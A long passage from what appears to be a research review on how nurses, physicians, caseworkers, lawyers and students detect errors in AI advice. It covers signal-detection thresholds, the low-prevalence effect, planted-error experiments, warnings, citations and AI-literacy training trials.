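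People could also move the bar for rejecting an output. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best place to set it, based on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 5% of outputs are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a worker should reject an output only when the signs of trouble are at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. Someone with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.97 would almost never see signs that strong, so they would accept practically everything. A lesson that only moves the bar can therefore bring such a worker up to the 95% accuracy they would get by accepting everything, but hardly any higher unless their sensitivity also improves.

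*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who can also choose how long to check. In its example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to repair, and 10 hours to deal with if nobody finds it. Checking is no longer worth the time once the error rate falls below about 0.85%. Above that rate, the ideal worker checks less as the AI improves, so the work gets faster but just as many errors get through. Making errors easier to find, for instance by linking each claim to its source, does reduce the number that get through.

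A worker who wants to stop checking must first know that the error rate is low enough. Lijo calculates that a worker would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%.

Lijo also finds that trusting the AI too much loses more time than trusting it too little. When errors are common enough, a worker in his example who thinks they are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per task, while one who thinks they are ten times more common loses about 7. He concludes that it is better to err on the side of paranoia. But the worker in his example never mistakes a good draft for a bad one. The clinicians did so about one time in six, and the case for paranoia is weaker for people who make that mistake.

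The rule works better if workers apply it to groups of outputs with different error rates than to a tool as a whole, but they need some clue to form the groups. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services. When a tool gave no indication of its confidence, reviewers had no basis for leaving any of its output unchecked. When it had to cite sources and state its confidence, they could skip checking about half of the output and usually keep the remaining errors within 1%. However, on summaries of long documents, the stated confidence barely helped reviewers identify which claims were wrong. A social worker with an AI-drafted note may do better to rely on her own knowledge of where the tool fails, and check the sentences about risk first.

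### When errors become rare

The calculations for more accurate AI assume that people would go on accepting and rejecting at the same rates, but research on visual search suggests that they wouldn't. When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers show the same effect.

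*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

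If AI errors work like rare targets, people will accept more of the AI's recommendations as it improves. Suppose the clinicians' d′ stays at 0.97, but they catch only 20% of wrong recommendations instead of 50%. They would then reject about 3.5% of right ones. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, 93% of their decisions would be right, much closer to the 95% they would get by accepting everything. But 40 of every 50 errors would get through instead of 25. If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, total harm would rise by about a quarter. Assuming that behaviour stays fixed as the AI improves therefore probably overstates both how much good output people would reject and how many errors they would catch.

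This evidence comes from people searching displays for letters, weapons or tumours, and reading a draft may be different. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a caseworker may never find out that a note was wrong. Caruso and colleagues report that in some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count more things as targets when real ones became rare. A worker who seldom hears about errors could therefore become either less or more likely to flag something as wrong.

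Vigilance may also fall for other reasons. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention. Incentives to check may weaken too. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, even perfect checking raises accuracy by only one percentage point, so a bonus for accurate work gives people little reason to check. In the model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

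Attempts to help people find rare targets have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt that tested seven measures, including slower responses and working in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and these also caused more false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by planting known targets among the ordinary trials and telling people afterwards how they had done. Misses fell without a shift in people's criterion for reporting a target, but mainly for the kind of target the researchers had planted. An employer who plants invented citations in practice drafts might therefore help lawyers catch invented citations but do little to help them notice omissions.

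### A simulation of error thresholds in nursing

Tajima asks how accurate an AI must be before nurses can safely use it. In the main model, the chance of a clinical error is the nurse's reliance on the AI multiplied by the AI's error rate. Reliance rises with the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience.

For a new nurse on a complex task, the AI would have to be right about 89% of the time to keep errors below 10%, and 78% of the time to keep them below 20%. For a nurse with ten years' experience on a simple task, the figures are 81% and 54%.

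Tajima estimated the link between accuracy and reliance from nine data points, none of them from nursing. They came from three experiments in which online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. He chose the effects of experience and difficulty himself, based on theory and earlier research. Varying these effects made little difference to the ranking of the situations, so the ranking is more believable than the exact thresholds. He also compares the thresholds with language models' accuracy on complex clinical tasks, which he puts at 50% to 70%, but that range comes from studies published in 2024 and is out of date.

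A more basic limitation is that the main model leaves out the nurse's ability to recognise bad advice. The simulated nurse follows right and wrong advice equally often (her d′ is zero). This omission matters a great deal, because when Tajima lets her follow wrong advice only half as often, the accuracy needed to keep a new nurse's errors on complex tasks below 20% falls from 78% to 52%.

In the main model, Tajima also assumes that a nurse who overrides the AI is always right. In another version, Tajima allows for the nurse's mistakes. If an experienced nurse doing a simple task is right at most 70% of the time on her own, no AI, however accurate, can bring the error rate below 10%, because she still overrides it too often.

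### When to reject everything

Rejecting all of an AI's output can be rational when a worker cannot tell good output from bad at all. Selective checking doesn't help in that case, so the worker must either accept everything or reject everything. Rejecting everything is better when e·L is greater than (1 − e)·G, meaning that the errors would do more harm than the good output would do good. For example, a clerk who must answer questions about a foreign country's law and has no way to look it up should probably not use a chatbot's answers, even if most of them are right.

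Rejecting everything can also be rational for people with some sensitivity to errors. If they catch half of the errors and reject 16.5% of good output, and the AI is wrong 5% of the time, accepting everything is the best of the three policies until a missed error is about 6 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. Selective judgement is best between about 6 and 32 times, and rejecting everything is best above that. These limits assume that checking takes no time or effort and that people can't adjust how strict they are. A worker who could become stricter as the stakes rose would have less reason to reject everything.

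The time needed to check a tool's output can by itself determine whether the tool is worth using. Ahuja points out that a tool can be worthwhile even if someone reviews all of its output, provided that checking is much quicker than doing the work, as when copying figures from a form. When checking takes nearly as long as deciding, the tool isn't worth using. A social worker who has to replay an hour's recording to verify a summary may reasonably write the note herself.

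Deliberate manipulation is another reason, because the rule relies on an average error rate, and an attacker can choose which outputs go wrong. A summariser that is right 99% of the time on ordinary documents may be far less reliable on one written to deceive it. A lawyer could sensibly refuse to rely on AI summaries of the other side's filings but still use them for her own firm's files.

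## Experiments on how workers treat correct and incorrect AI advice

Researchers can test whether workers follow AI advice when they should by writing the advice themselves, making some of it wrong on purpose, and recording what people do with each piece. This is often hard to tell from hospital records, which may show that a nurse followed an alert but not whether she should have. The experiments are less realistic, though, because the patients are usually invented or long since discharged, and a participant's mistakes harm nobody.

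### Nurses who trusted wrong advice less and still accepted it

Choudhury and colleagues gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional cases each. Every case came with a diagnosis and a recommendation from an AI. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was right. They gained ten points for a good decision and lost ten for a bad one. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about a sixth of the right ones (112 of 680). The worked example on signal detection uses these totals.

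On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones, before anyone had told them which were which. So on average they noticed something, but they still accepted the wrong advice half of the time. A nurse whose trust drops from 5.5 to 4.7 may still lean towards accepting the advice. She may also accept it to save effort, or because she has no way to verify it. The researchers point out that the averages cannot show that any one person recognised an error and then accepted it. But an employer who had surveyed only trust would have overestimated how well these clinicians were handling wrong advice.

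In both sets of cases, the first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. In one group of 34, average trust rose from 5.0 to 5.4 over the first four cases and fell to 3.6 at the fifth, but 16 people still accepted the wrong recommendation, as did 12 of the 34 in the other group. Participants then worked through another 16 cases with feedback after each one, but the gap between their trust in right and wrong advice did not detectably widen. This is discouraging because few workers get feedback so quickly, although with only 68 participants, a modest improvement could easily have gone undetected. In exploratory analyses, the gap was wider among people with more than ten years' experience and narrower in cases that participants found hard. Both findings need repeating.

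The 50% figure is an unreliable estimate of how often nurses accept bad advice. The participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not verify their licences or employers. GPT-4 drafted the cases from a 2010 textbook, and one physician approved them. Nurses do not usually diagnose patients, which probably made the errors harder to spot than they would be on a ward. But the AI was wrong more often than right, and participants found this out as they went along, so they had good reason to become warier than they would be with a tool that is right 95% of the time. It is hard to say whether the diagnostic task or the high error rate affected the result more.

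Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists followed correct AI advice more than incorrect advice but mostly relied on their own judgement. Specialists reading images in their own field may need the AI less than nurses doing a physician's task.

### Misleading predictions about monitored patients

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of The Ohio State University ran a much larger experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, described in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or with both.

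Participants were judged on how much higher they rated their concern for emergency patients than for the others. They did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A loss can exceed 100% because participants can end up more worried about the patients who were not in danger. Suppose a student's average concern without AI is 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8, and a 110% loss would turn it into −0.3.

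The AI did badly on some cases that participants handled easily on their own, so in principle they could have made up for its weaknesses. Instead, its misleading predictions led them to misjudge those cases. Morey, Rayo and Woods believe participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were right, and do not attribute this to a lack of effort. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the annotations did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

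The experiment was large enough that its results are unlikely to be due to chance, and concern ratings can show when advice sways people without fully persuading them. But most participants were undergraduates, and 12 nurses are too few to show whether practising nurses would do better. The percentages also describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't measure the average effect of installing such a tool. If every prediction were as good or as bad as these, the gains and losses would cancel out when a little over a third of predictions were misleading. A hospital might still reject the tool, because better ratings for nine patients don't make up for missing an emergency in a tenth.

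### People with little to check the advice against

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested AI explanations on 111 junior medical students. One group answered 25 exam-style questions without help, another saw correct explanations, and the third saw plausible but misleading ones. According to Solan (2026), in *Study*, the unaided students got 21% right, those with correct explanations 23%, and those with misleading ones 9%. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the one the explanation promoted, compared with 25% among unaided students. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence about equally, from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale.

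Guessing would get 20% of these five-option questions right, so these students had almost nothing to test an explanation against. It is less clear why the correct explanations helped so little when the misleading ones steered students so strongly. Perhaps the misleading ones, which the researchers built to be persuasive, pushed harder towards one option. On the questions with the most persuasive misleading explanations, 82% of students chose the promoted wrong answer, compared with 42% on the less persuasive ones. The trial shows that a convincing wrong explanation can mislead many people who cannot check it, but it cannot measure how well anyone tells good explanations from bad, because each student saw only one kind.

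Knowledge seems to offer some protection against bad AI advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment led by the department's Orson Xu and published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI. When a language model explained the AI's answer, lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% if the answer was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when a wrong answer came with a convincing explanation.

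The two groups had different tasks, however. Zewe explains in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people only had to say whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had to list the possible diagnoses. Medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians, and they deferred more to wrong advice. Xu explains that experts test the AI's reasoning against what they already know, while novices treat the reasoning as part of the evidence. A new caseworker reading a chatbot's account of a benefit rule is probably in the novice's position, even if she knows her clients well.

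### Caseworkers, office staff and lawyers

The best-known older experiments on public officials are three studies in the Netherlands by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), the last of which used civil servants. They compared how readily people followed a prediction from an algorithm and the same prediction from a human expert when other information pointed the other way. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the studies. Participants in the second study showed "selective adherence", meaning that they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, but the civil servants did not. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used to police childcare benefits, which may have made them more cautious. The comparison tests whether people favour algorithms over experts, but civil servants could follow both equally and still do so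 too often.

More recently, in *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested language-model chatbots with caseworkers at nonprofits who help clients with programmes such as food stamps. Without a chatbot, the caseworkers gave accurate answers 49% of the time. The researchers then showed them suggestions from chatbots whose accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a report from the same project, reports an average improvement in accuracy of 40%, with the biggest gains in the most difficult cases. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, say that newer staff benefited most.

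This is good evidence that such a chatbot can help with difficult rules. But people who are right only half the time can improve a lot just by accepting most of a fairly accurate chatbot's suggestions, so an average gain does not show that caseworkers recognised the bad ones.

When an AI agent does the work, an error can be several steps back from anything the worker sees. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals spent half an hour using an agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the written instructions stated. Without guidance, the agent tended to invent a stand-in for leaving and then predict it from the same data it had used to define it, so the model's apparent accuracy of more than 90% was meaningless. Of the 20 notebooks participants handed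 in, 11 had this flaw, and 5 of the other 9 presented no trained model.

People who left more to the agent finished more of the task but produced invalid work more often. Those who knew more about data science tended to break the task up and check each part, and they finished less of it. Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. The study had 20 participants and did not randomly assign them, so it can only suggest reasons for these differences. The participants included software engineers and data scientists, so clerks doing the same task might well have missed the flaw more often.

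Planted-error experiments with practising lawyers are harder to find. Some public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries are harder to detect than false citations. One described legal research tools that cite real cases for principles those cases don't contain. For *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), John, Singh and Panachakel surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they checked AI citations by hand. Those who had come across several fabricated citations scored 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. Finding fabrications may teach students to check, but students who check more will also find more fabrications, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. It also doesn't show whether the students who check can spot a real case that does not support the point it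 is cited for.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reliance depends partly on how the tool presents its answer. In the Columbia study, people deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own view. Even the physicians did this, and language-model explanations influenced them especially strongly when the explanations came first. The physicians' resistance to bad advice seems to have depended partly on already having a diagnosis in mind. Zewe reports a suggestion that tools should make users commit to a hypothesis before showing them the AI's.

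People who answer before seeing AI advice still accept some wrong advice and reject some right advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their own answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%).

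In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people whose first judgement differed from the AI's were even less willing to change their minds, taking its advice in only about a third of the cases where it was right. Judging first probably makes people favour their own opinion, whether or not it is right. This could easily lead a new caseworker to make worse decisions if her chatbot is right more often than she is. None of these results establishes that judging first makes people better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

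### Warnings and disclosed limits

A general disclaimer doesn't show workers which outputs to doubt, so unless it prompts them to check something, it can only make them more skeptical of every output. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reported roughly this result from an experiment in which 400 online workers answered law school admission questions and made numerical estimates with advice from a language model. Some saw a disclaimer about relying on the advice, some saw its uncertain parts highlighted, and some got advice that left the answer implicit. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate.

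Warnings may work better when the AI's answer is easy to check. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students imagined they were clinicians and sorted tissue samples for signs of a made-up disease. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another the equivalent, that it was correct 80% of the time, and told a third nothing. Warning people about errors reduced how far they took on the AI's bias. But the samples were patterns of dark and light cells, so a student who doubted the AI could look again and see which colour predominated. A clerk who has only a summary of a file would have to open the file to check it.

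*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of telling people about a specific weakness in an AI, which ought to help more because it gives them a reason to doubt some outputs and not others. In the study, 418 British adults rated an AI's predictions for 15 photographs of skin lesions. One of the five introductions showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. People who got this introduction differed from a group that had seen no examples in how closely their case-by-case trust matched the AI's accuracy, but only on some measures. The choice of introduction explained about 3% of the variation in that match, while the set of photographs people happened to get explained about 31%.

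Participants did not have to accept or reject anything, so the experiment does not show whether the disclosure would have changed their decisions. The disclosed weakness was also hard to use, because someone looking at a single photograph cannot tell whether a small rotation would have changed the result. A warning such as "This tool often drops the last pages of long files" would be more useful to a clerk, who could go straight to those pages. Even a warning that specific can fail. The professionals in the study by Ma and colleagues had read that their data did not record who left, but most of those who presented a model still handed in a circular one.

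### Explanations and citations

Unlike warnings, explanations can contain a clue about the particular answer, but they have had mixed results. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's help, and adding an analysis written by a language model did not change their accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) added predicted outcomes to the AI's recommendations. Participants then overrode fewer of the wrong recommendations, only 29.1%, but overall accuracy stayed at about 66%. Presumably they had also become more willing to accept correct recommendations, which would be a change in response bias.

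Explanations of the AI's predictions have helped specialists a little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to finding melanomas and clearing harmless moles, so the gain cannot have come only from calling more moles cancerous. However, 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of genetic syndromes, explanations raised clinicians' confidence when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, both by more than predictions alone did, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on. In the Columbia study, clinicians did best with only the prediction.

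Lawyers and nurses are more likely to see citations than any other kind of explanation. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each source supported the AI's answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer. The table covers the cases in which the physician and the AI could not both have been right, and gives d′ and the criterion, calculated from the published counts.

| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to the AI's right answer | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | d′ | Criterion |
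|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| None supports the AI | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 1.0 | +0.9 |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Physicians were much more willing to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong, when a source seemed to support it. They were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than when they saw no support, and may have been worse, but the d′ figures are rough because there were only 23 and 25 cases of wrong advice. The counts do not prove that the citations caused the difference, because the physicians decided for themselves what counted as support, and someone already inclined to agree with the AI may have read its sources generously.

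Following the sources was reasonable. On questions where most of the physicians saw support in at least one source, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% where they saw none. This approach fails when a source seems to support the AI's answer but doesn't, a problem the public defender also complained of in legal research tools.

Designers can also change the form of the advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on difficult items that the AI had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) includes a version in which the AI only named treatment plans to avoid. This had little effect overall, but when the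 AI wrongly warned against good plans, the share of decisions in favour of those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

### Forcing a second look

Some tools make the user assess the AI before deciding. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a 2024 experiment with 20 physicians, asked half of them whether an AI's list of ten diagnoses included the correct one. These physicians diagnosed no more accurately than the others, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. With ten physicians in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The step also gave the physicians no new information, since they had only the patient's history and the AI's list to judge from.

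In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by contrast, one kind of explanation made the AI's mistakes obvious at a glance, and overreliance in that group fell to 0%. The group was small and the task artificial, and few real errors are so easy to expose. Still, people do seem to reject a wrong answer once they can see that it is wrong, so a second look is more likely to help if it leads to evidence. For example, a social worker will probably say yes to a prompt that asks whether she is happy with the draft note, but a prompt that plays the ten seconds of recording behind the phrase "suicidal thoughts" would let her check what the mother said.

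## Experiments on whether training improves judgement of AI

Doctors who have taken 20 hours of AI literacy training still do worse when an AI gives them wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan whose training had covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors for three of the six patients. These physicians scored 14.0 percentage points lower than those given unaltered recommendations, after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

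According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned marks for their final diagnosis and also for listing plausible diagnoses, giving the evidence for and against each, and proposing sensible next steps.

The average over all six patients understates the effect of the errors, because only three patients' recommendations contained them. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the patients with wrong advice would be about 28 points. Still, the physicians did not simply copy the advice. On the final diagnosis alone, the group with errors averaged 76.1% and the other group 90.5%, which by the same reasoning means the first group scored about 62% on the patients with wrong advice. Some physicians who scored well may never have looked at the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

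The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to AI errors, but it cannot show what effect the training had, because every participant had taken the course. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course removed almost half of the damage. If they would have lost 14, as the trained doctors did, it made no difference. If they would have lost 8, it made things worse, perhaps by encouraging doctors to consult ChatGPT more. To measure the course's effect, researchers would need to include both trained and untrained doctors, and give some in each group sound advice and the rest faulty advice.

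The trial also had no group that worked without AI. A physician who rejected a wrong recommendation and diagnosed the patient as she would have alone could still score lower than a colleague who was shown a correct one. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute the label "automation bias" and argue against uniform scepticism. The missing comparison partly supports their objection to the label. They also have a good case on scepticism, because the physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and doubting everything would probably have lowered their score. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises a related argument that Rodman and Zwaan developed in 2026, that these systems should be judged by whether a doctor and a model together reason better than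 the doctor alone. That is a sensible test of whether to adopt a tool, but a hospital would still want to know how its doctors perform when the tool is wrong.

### Trained physicians with and without the AI

In an earlier study by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians took AI training, and the researchers then gave only some of them access to a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% on average and those with conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each patient.

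However, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it. They probably rejected some of its good advice or never asked for it. So physicians with similar training seem to have relied on the AI too much when its advice contained planted errors and too little when it didn't. People can make both mistakes if they only partly recognise which advice is good.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant gain when American physicians had access to a language model. This doesn't show that the training produced the 27.5 points, because the two trials involved different doctors in different countries, and the Pakistani physicians had a lot of room to improve on 42.6%. Only a trial with an untrained group in the same hospitals could separate the effect of the course from these differences.

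Qazi, Ali and colleagues published a third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in June 2026. All 72 physicians had AI training and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers averaged the assessments of three language models from different families to produce these ratings. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

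Their training had therefore left room for improvement. It is unclear which of the two cues caused the improvement, or whether physicians also became warier of sound advice that got a poor rating. The cues may also work less well outside the trial, because a second model can probably spot an error a researcher has written into a recommendation more easily than one that several models would make themselves.

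### Knowing more about AI and judging it better

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate, and 94 did not change. The students who did worst at first improved most, although they also had the most room to improve.

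Afterwards, students rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those it had helped and those it had harmed both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy had not changed. Students could apparently tell that the chatbot had influenced them, but not whether it had made them more or less accurate. Course feedback forms can therefore mislead, since a student who says "the AI really helped me think" may be one of the 26 it harmed. All the students heard the lecture, so the exercise cannot show whether more would have gone wrong without it.

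*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared a role-play course with an 11-minute video on the history of AI. In the course, American adults play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose between responses to earn a reward, and they get short explanations of topics such as hallucination. Of the 274 participants in the analysis, those who took the course rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 against 51.4 for those who watched the video.

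Trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale among people who took the role-play course, and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the comparison group, who watched a video. The difference between the two falls was well within what chance could produce. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell in both groups because both had heard about AI's limitations. Without the comparison group, the fall could have been wrongly attributed to the role-play, and any employer who measures trust before and after a course without such a group could make the same mistake.

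Participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to give to charity, hand over money for no stated cause, or book a particular hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the course, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Persuasion was less common in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so people may have become more resistant in general. Fan and colleagues see signs that they had become more discerning, because among those who paid, the course group gave more to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). These averages are weak evidence because they come from small groups and exclude everyone who refused to pay. The experiment also tested resistance to persuasion, which is a different skill from noticing an error such as a wrong dose.

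In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) propose making well-calibrated trust an explicit goal of teaching about AI. They expect students to develop this trust by learning how a system works, for example by sorting cards by hand, drawing the sorting rule as a decision tree and then writing it in code. The idea is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Comparisons with untrained people

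There appear to be no trials from 2025 or 2026 that compared trained and untrained nurses, clerks or lawyers on how they handled both right and wrong AI output. This is the largest gap in the evidence on training, given how many employers now buy courses for these workers.

*Artificial intelligence literacy and associations with thriving at work among nurses*, a Chinese study, acknowledges that research on nurses relies mostly on surveys taken at one point in time. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* found that nurses in one Romanian hospital were more likely to follow procedure when using an AI early-warning system if they knew more about the law on AI. Nurses with earlier training also followed procedure more often, but this link weakened once the researchers took legal knowledge into account, and it was no longer significant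 in a further analysis. Training may not explain the link, because conscientious nurses may be more likely both to sign up for courses and to follow procedure. Following procedure also doesn't mean that a nurse knows which warnings to doubt.

The closest study to the missing trial is *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), which took place in a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They discussed faulty answers, guessed whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, and revised the prompt if it didn't. Two days later, they and pupils who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems on topics the workshop had not covered.

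Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts and untrained pupils 66.7%. For good prompts, the figures were 74.4% and 79.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a poor prompt had produced an inadequate answer, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time and untrained pupils 27.9%.

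These rates allow a rough signal detection calculation, with good prompts in place of right recommendations.

| Pupils | Good prompts accepted | Poor prompts accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 0.62 | −0.35 |
| No workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 0.38 | −0.62 |

On these figures, the trained pupils were both better at telling good prompts from poor ones and stricter overall, though the evidence that they became stricter is stronger. Clerc and colleagues found a clear drop in acceptance of suggested prompts, but the drops for poor and good prompts did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The evidence of discernment was better in the next step, when pupils judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct. The trained pupils' judgements depended more on whether the prompt had been good.

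The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less engaged than those who came. A poor prompt is also easier to examine than a fluent case note with one false sentence. Still, the study tested behaviour on new problems after a delay, and it counted good prompts as well as bad ones. A hospital could copy the design with two wards and a set of AI-drafted notes. A questionnaire would not be an adequate substitute, because the pupils' descriptions of their attitudes and habits did not reliably predict what they did.

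### Training that teaches people to use the tool

Some courses mainly teach people to write better prompts, which may lead them to rely on a tool more, including when it is wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with management consultants that included a task GPT-4 handled badly. The consultants had to write a memo justifying a business recommendation, using interview comments and financial data. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus an overview of how to use it.

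Consultants with GPT-4 alone did 13 percentage points worse than those without AI, and those who also got the overview did 24 points worse, according to MIT Sloan. Dell'Acqua explained that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI. That may explain why AI users did worse, but not why the overview added another 11 points. The overview may have made consultants more confident in the tool, or they may have used the tool for more of the memo.

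A current model might well get the memo right, but the comparison is still valuable because it separates the effect of the instruction from that of the AI. Few later studies of professionals do this.

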